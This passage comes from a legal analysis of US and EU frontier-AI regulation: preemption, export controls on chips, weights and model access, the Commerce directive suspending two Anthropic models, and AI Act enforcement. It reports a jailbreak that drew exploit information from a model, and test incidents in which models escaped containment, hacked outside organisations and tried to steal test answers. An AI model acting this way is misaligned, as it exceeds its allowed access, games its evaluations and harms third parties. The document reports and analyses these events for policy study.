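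*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from elsewhere. The Supreme Court let the law stand and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies behave in other states. An AI law written the same way would apply to models offered in California, wherever the developer trained them. A law that tried to control how a Texas company trains a model in Texas for Texan customers would be much more open to challenge.

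Courts can still strike down a state law because it conflicts with another state's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on lorries, when Arkansas required straight ones and nearly every other state allowed them. A lorry crossing both states would have had to change its mudguards on the way. AI laws don't usually conflict like that, because a company that must report an accident within 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another can meet the shorter deadline. Two states would create the kind of conflict in *Bibb* if they required incompatible versions of the same model.

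### Federal preemption

Congress can remove state method rules. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed up to then, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make the draft harmful overall as written.

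A clause like this reverses the usual advice to state drafters. Rules on training or securing a model are relatively safe under the First Amendment, but the clause covers them because they regulate development. A rule on what a chatbot may say is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge but might fall outside the clause. A state that expects federal preemption could attach its security and testing duties to offering a model to residents, though a judge may decide that this still regulates development.

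Representative Scott Peters supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. The November version instead sets minimum federal standards, and Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act does too. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

Calling a federal law a floor doesn't prevent every conflict with state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car-safety statute expressly preserved lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over an inadequate drug warning even though federal officials had approved the label. If Congress adopts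 licensing, a developer with federal approval could cite *Geier* against a state that orders it to withhold the same model, and the state would cite *Wyeth*. Congress could settle the point by stating in the law that federal approval does not authorise a release that state law prohibits.

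## Controlling who may receive a model through export licences and publication limits

Unlike an approval law, which governs whether a developer may release a model, an export rule governs who may receive it, usually according to the recipient's country. Export law appeals to officials who want to act quickly, because the statute already exists and the Commerce Department can sometimes impose a licence requirement by letter. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic such a letter, and the company's two most capable models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

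### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, explains that the president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, which keeps a list of controlled items and requires licences to export them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The State Department controls weapons exports separately under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

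An exporter has to ask what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The control list gives each item a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Most everyday goods aren't on the list and can go to most countries without a licence, but they may need one if the buyer is in an embargoed country or on a government blacklist.

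"Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, and it can be exported without shipping anything. A "release" happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting an item, through conversation or in writing. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled chip design to an Iranian colleague is deemed to have exported it to Iran, unless the colleague has a green card or asylum.

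Mistakes can be expensive because civil liability doesn't depend on fault. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions, after using the wrong legal test.

The EAR generally don't apply to published information, which includes anything on a public website, in a library or in a paper submitted to a journal. They usually don't apply to research that its authors intend to publish either. This exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software, or files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned rules from the 1990s that denied the exclusion to encryption code posted online. Where the exclusion applies, the EAR rarely conflict with the First Amendment, because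 people can publish without a licence.

### Chips, weights, access and answers

An export rule for AI can control four things, and the constitutional risk rises as the rule gets closer to regulating the content of the model's output.

| Target | What needs a licence | Kind of rule | Does it turn on content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sending processors abroad | Method | No |
| Weights | Sending a copy of the model abroad | Method | Not if the trigger is training compute |
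| Hosted access | Letting a foreign person use a model that stays on the developer's servers | Method | Depends on why the rule covers that model |
| Single outputs | Giving a foreign person an answer that contains controlled information | Output | Yes |

The newest chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to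 about 760 H100s.

Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't buy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to close that gap. The affected companies would have trouble raising a free speech claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

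Controlling individual outputs is far more difficult. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers them, because its definitions of controlled information apply whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute and an ITAR specialist asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to trick them. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category, though the testers didn't build anything to check the answers.

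Just Security argues that if a user in China gets such an answer, the company that deployed the model is the exporter and the user is the recipient, because the company controls who gets access and what safeguards apply. The exclusion for published material applies only sometimes, since a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody had published, and a reply to one person isn't a publication. The company would also need to know each user's nationality and location, which users can easily lie about.

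This is a plausible reading of the regulations, but applying it to a public chatbot would create a serious First Amendment problem. Officials would have to read an answer to find out whether it needed a licence, and strict liability for every answer would push developers to block lawful material, as the Supreme Court feared in *Smith v. California*. The government's best precedent is *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer who had conspired to send naval technology to China. The court called the arms-export rules content-neutral because they aimed at national security rather than ideas. But it ruled three years before *Reed*, and a court applying *Reed* might well disagree.

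Judges sometimes avoid deciding whether export licensing is constitutional. Christopher Stagg's law firm challenged ITAR licensing on constitutional grounds, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) dismissed the challenge because the firm's plans didn't need a licence.

Controls are easier to manage for a developer's own staff than for all the users of a public chatbot, because staff are a known group of people under contract. A laboratory can log what foreign employees ask an unreleased model and limit who may use it, as universities and defence contractors already do with controlled research.

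### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why BIS chose weights instead of the rest of the model. Developers often publish a model's basic architecture, and others can work it out, but training a new set of weights takes an enormous number of chips. BIS feared that advanced models would help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks.

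The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to JD Supra. Sending them to any country required a licence, and BIS would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Licence exceptions eased these restrictions for close allies. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says the rule also covered weights produced abroad with American technology. It also describes a warning to US cloud companies about training a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

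The rule exempted open weights, however much computation was used to train them. BIS also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little. Exempting open weights kept the rule from restricting publication, where a First Amendment challenge would have been strongest. But a developer needed permission to put a copy of a controlled model in a guarded data centre in a country without an exception, and could publish the same weights worldwide without permission. This is an odd result for a rule meant to keep models from adversaries, and it is easier to defend as a legal compromise than as a safety policy.

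Sources disagree about whether the weights control still exists because its status changed in stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. Many people then called it rescinded, but BIS hadn't formally rescinded it. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and Pillsbury, a law firm, warned exporters that it remained legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the rescission on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed the weights control, 4E091.

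No standing entry on the control list therefore covers frontier weights as such. A developer still can't assume it may export closed weights freely, because the EAR also restrict unlisted items when the buyer or the intended use is dangerous enough. The events of June showed how far BIS thought its authority over unlisted items extended.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the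 government about it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It had sent them to Nvidia about chips, but the law firm HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

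Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter didn't explain the danger and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

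A second letter on June 26 dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the listed partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists them, including earlier government access to models that advance national-security capabilities and faster reporting of jailbreaks. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies,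 which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The fullest account of the legal problems is Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

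One objection is that information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't identify that other item. Commerce could answer that the EAR already control technology for developing "intrusion software", which breaks into computers, and that a model able to write working attack code supplies that technology. This answer is reasonable for Mythos 5 but weaker for the reported jailbreak, because the EAR entry for that technology excludes disclosing vulnerabilities to people who will fix them.

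Commerce had a bigger problem in treating access as an export, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled code or technology, and Mayer Brown point out that those opinions were still on BIS's website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS lacked it.

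The department could reply that old advice about renting computing power doesn't bind it when the service writes attack code on request, and that a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. It could add that any answer might itself contain controlled technology, but that argument supports a control on those answers, and the letter covered all access, including harmless requests such as writing a poem. BIS's November chip rule is more cautious. It requires a licence for hardware because of how a data centre will use it, and doesn't declare remote use to be an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

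The letter's worldwide scope is hard to reconcile with a provision about named countries. Commerce would justify it by pointing out that anyone can pass on access or answers to a Chinese agency, but that reasoning would let BIS extend every rule about a few countries to all countries. The emerging-technology provision isn't limited to named countries, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. However, it applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment.

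These objections look stronger than the replies, but Commerce might still have won in court. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a challenger is mostly limited to arguing that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing company on the export blacklist argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and the D.C. Circuit held that this argument was unlikely to succeed.

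### The speech objections

Foreign customers overseas probably had no First Amendment claim. Americans who lost a model they used for reading and writing had a stronger claim, as did foreign nationals living in the United States, whom the First Amendment also protects. Anthropic could have claimed a right to address people abroad. In *Bullfrog Films v. Wick* (1988), the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that American filmmakers lose First Amendment protection when their audience is foreign.

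The government would argue that it restricted the models for their ability to break into computers, regardless of what their output expressed. *Corley* supports this argument where the output is code for a machine to run. The Amazon report is a mixed case, since most of it concerned lists of flaws for a person to read, and the model only once wrote code to exploit a flaw. The government could also point out that Anthropic's other models remained available, and that in the TikTok case the Supreme Court deferred to predictions about national security.

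Even under intermediate scrutiny, the letter fit its aim poorly. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same attack. Shutting off Fable 5 therefore kept little from an attacker, unless officials had evidence they didn't share. The burden was very large by comparison, because Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the model. Commerce might blame the company for cutting off Americans too, but the letter took effect at once and left no time to build a way to tell Americans from other users.

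HSF Kramer report that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. *Paxton* would be little help in defending a nationality check that makes everyone show a passport before using a chatbot, because a Canadian student in Boston, for example, also has a right to read the answers.

The letter also lacked the features that courts expect of a licensing scheme for speech: criteria for getting a licence, a deadline for a decision and prompt review by a judge. If a court had found that the First Amendment covered access to the models, these omissions would have been the easiest ground for ruling against Commerce.

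### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the only reported court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 the company sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to vacate the directive and describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

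MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The latter lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block an earlier attempt to ban TikTok. The emerging-technology provision in Commerce's letter also incorporates the exemption, so Legion could have argued that a chatbot's answers are informational materials. It is unclear whether that argument would have worked, because Congress wrote the exemption with finished works in mind.

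Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and no judge ruled on these questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complaining that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government can't always end a lawsuit by withdrawing the restriction being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the FBI had taken him off it, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back. A future customer in Legion's position with the money and a reason to continue could cite *Fikre* to argue that its suit should go on.

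### Limits on publishing research

Telling researchers not to publish is harder to justify than any licence for chips or model access, because it stops Americans from sharing ideas with each other. The government's best-known success in blocking publication, which was brief, came in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private person works it out.

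In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked the magazine from publishing the article. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would only restrict the magazine's freedom to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the papers were historical and no statute authorised an injunction. While *The Progressive* appealed, another newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the article appeared that November.

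The case is weak support for restricting AI research. One trial judge decided it, no appeals court reviewed it, and the secret came out anyway. Judge Warren could rely on a statute, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI research. The government also generally can't classify work that it neither owns nor controls. Most AI papers are much less directly linked to a specific disaster than a description of a bomb is.

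Cryptography may come closest to the exception. A reliable method of breaking a widely used cipher would let anyone who read it decrypt messages or forge signatures immediately. On December 3, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it, and private findings by the two companies had prompted the alarm. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a common standard for protecting internet traffic.

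The companies replied on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. VandeHei (2026) compared the episode to "a secret regulatory regime" in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing the accounts.

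If the NSA only asked, the companies were free to agree. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended a similar voluntary arrangement, in which cryptographers would send papers to the NSA before publishing them. A request becomes a First Amendment problem when officials back it with threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A court might look closely at how the NSA put its request, because both companies depend on the government's goodwill and Anthropic had recently lost its best models because of a letter, but nothing reported so far shows a threat.

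The EAR would be a poor tool for turning such a request into an order, because they restrict secret findings more than published ones. A researcher can take a finding outside the regulations by publishing it, but a finding kept secret remains subject to them, because the EAR cover technology for equipment that defeats encryption. A laboratory that confines a discovery to a small team may therefore need a licence, or an exception, before a foreign member of that team can read it.

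Secrecy also harms defenders. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few companies. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw and wait before publishing it. A law could require a similar delay for a specific, working attack on a widely used system if the government persuaded a judge within days that publication would cause serious and immediate harm. Such a law would have some chance of surviving in court. But replacing a cipher across the internet takes years, and a ban that long would be much harder to defend than one lasting weeks.

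### What an export rule for models should specify

A rule has to say which of the four targets it controls. "Exporting a frontier model" could mean sending the weights to Singapore, answering a question from Toronto or hiring a French engineer. If the target is hosted access, Congress should say so in the statute, because BIS's own opinions are the best evidence against any rule that relies on the present wording. A workable clause might read:

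"A provider must obtain a licence before knowingly giving a person in a listed country, or an organisation headquartered there, access to a model that completes the agency's published set of attacks on a test network. No licence is required if a model already available in that country can do the same."

This clause applies based on what the software does, so officials don't have to judge the quality of its writing. It covers named countries, which fits a concern about foreign intelligence services better than a ban on every non-American. Because it requires a comparison with available models, Commerce would have had to consider in June whether blocking Fable 5 denied anyone capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The comparison also weakens the rule each time a foreign developer catches up. A legislature may dislike this, but by then the danger has spread anyway.

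"Knowingly" matters because users can hide where they are. The provider should have to screen accounts and respond to warning signs, but it should not be penalized each time a user deceives it. The same standard should apply to jailbreaks, since no developer can yet prevent all of them. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. BIS could adopt a similar scale after public comment, so that a minor jailbreak would lead to a repair and only a severe one would lead to a suspension.

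Foreign nationals inside the United States need separate treatment. Foreign employees who can copy the weights, or use a version without safeguards, can work under a security plan that BIS approves. The rule should not cover foreign members of the public who use the ordinary product, since that would require checking every user's nationality.

BIS will still want an emergency power, and some dangers will require action before a rulemaking can be completed. An emergency letter should include the evidence, in a classified annex if necessary, and specify what the company must fix. It should expire after perhaps 14 days unless a court extends it. For the deadline to have much effect, Congress would have to restore judicial review of such letters.

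The rule should not cover published research. Open weights are a harder choice, because the exclusion for published material currently lets a developer avoid a control on weights by publishing them. If Congress wants to close that gap, it should do so in a separate section that covers only models that have shown a severe and specific capability in testing. It should expect to defend that section as a restriction on publishing.

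## EU duties on how the most capable models are built and released

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer can release a frontier model without a license or any other permission. But the developer must have a process for finding and reducing the model's risks, and the European Commission can order changes or a recall after release. These are method rules, although some of the risks come from what a model says.

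### A product-safety law

The Act is modelled on EU laws for products such as toys and lifts, which require manufacturers to check that a product is safe before selling it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces part of the law as amended in July, uses the same terms as those laws, such as withdrawal, recall and "placing on the market". A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU as part of its business, even for free. The law applies equally to a French company and a Californian company with customers in Spain.

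The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of a general-purpose model: keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary resembles the one California's AB 2013 requires, so xAI will have to publish something similar about the models it offers in Europe, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides.

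### Which models get the extra duties

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, so the EU rules cover more models.

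The Act allows for the threshold wrongly including some models and missing others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria for doing so in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* include how many people use the model, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

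Developers who publish a model's weights still have these duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. By contrast, the 2025 US control on model weights exempted models whose weights were published.

### What Article 55 requires

The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
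- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

None of these duties bans a model from producing a specific sentence. But the second duty depends on what counts as a systemic risk, and the Act's introductory recitals list the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among such risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission wants developers of the most advanced models to guard against hacking, models that escape human control, and disasters involving chemicals, pathogens, radiation or nuclear material. It also wants them to deal with harmful manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights.

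A chatbot manipulates people almost entirely by talking to them. In the United States, a company would compare a duty to assess that risk to the reporting requirement on harm to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In the EU, a court would ask whether the duty is proportionate and wouldn't treat it as suspect just because it concerns content.

### How the Code of Practice works

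Article 55 is short, so a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out roughly these steps for developers.

1. **Write a framework.** The developer sets out how it will assess and reduce risks, and who in the company is responsible. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model.

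2. **List the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and describe how each could lead to harm.

3. **Set acceptance levels.** For each compulsory risk, the developer defines tiers, normally by what a model can do, and explains when the risk would be unacceptable. One tier for cyber offence might be "breaks into a typical company network without human help". The developer must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss things.

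4. **Test.** Evaluators try to bring out the model's full abilities, as a determined attacker would. The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as past incidents and expert forecasts, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. It must normally use independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified.

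5. **Decide.** The developer goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict the release, or hold the model back. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

6. **Keep watching.** After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

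Suppose the model in step 3 completes most of a simulated break-in but fails at the last stage. It hasn't reached the tier, but it may be inside the safety margin. The developer could train it to refuse such tasks, add a filter, or limit access to vetted customers, and then test whether people can get round those measures.

The Code mentions all of these safeguards, along with removing material from the training data. A developer may therefore comply by changing what its model says, but can usually choose how. The security commitments are simpler and require the developer to protect the weights from outsiders and its own staff until it publishes or deletes them.

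The main weakness is step 3, because the developer chooses its own acceptance levels. Two companies could get identical test results and reach opposite decisions about release while both following their own frameworks. The AI Office can question a lax framework but doesn't approve it in advance. Writing the levels down early still helps, because a company that relaxes them just before a profitable launch has to explain the change to the AI Office.

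### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. This fits its position in California, where it objects to describing its training data but hasn't sued over SB 53. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

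Providers that refuse to sign the Code still have the same legal duties. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor an official technical standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for every duty that applies to its models. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, but the Commission must take a signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

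### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). It can now demand documents, and can test a model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can then require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

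A US agency would be safest asking a judge to stop a release, but the Commission can make that decision itself, and the company has to sue to overturn it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the response.

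A lack of technical capacity could limit enforcement more than a lack of legal power. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on October 9, 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

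### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

Two of those incidents may lead to the first formal investigations under these rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reports that two models, including OpenAI's flagship Sol, escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

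Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on October 14 that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She didn't name the recipients. Five days earlier, she had told the expert panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

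On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission hasn't confirmed this. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Neither a request nor an investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

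### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the two provisions together mean that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Some lawyers have argued since October that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because both happened during tests.

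Another exclusion, for models made solely for scientific research, is much less useful to them, because both companies develop models to sell.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, gives this view some support because it covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that providers should evaluate models "in particular" before first placing them on the market, so their duties would have to begin before the day of release.

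The companies can answer that the duty to test early becomes enforceable only once the model is on sale. A regulator could then ask whether the developer had tested it properly, but couldn't punish a developer for an accident with a model that never reached the market. This reading gives effect to both provisions and may appeal to a court wary of fining someone under an unclear rule.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) wouldn't apply if a model was already on sale in the EU when it was tested, because the testing wouldn't have come before the model's release. Much of the case may therefore depend on when the companies tested and released each model. The Commission could also leave the escaped models aside and treat the incidents as evidence of poor security or risk assessment for the models that the companies were already selling.

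Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Although the agents attacked real companies, this definition fits badly because neither developer meant its model to leave the test environment.

OpenAI's conduct may help the Commission a little. According to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. But a company can report an incident as a precaution without conceding that the law applies.

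*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. That is doubtful for a model that a company never sells. The recitals also exempt a model used only for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. SB 53 expressly requires reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. A legislature copying the EU law could narrow the gap by adding one sentence: "The exclusion for testing does not apply to a failure to contain a model that gains access to another person's computer system."

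### How a developer could challenge a decision

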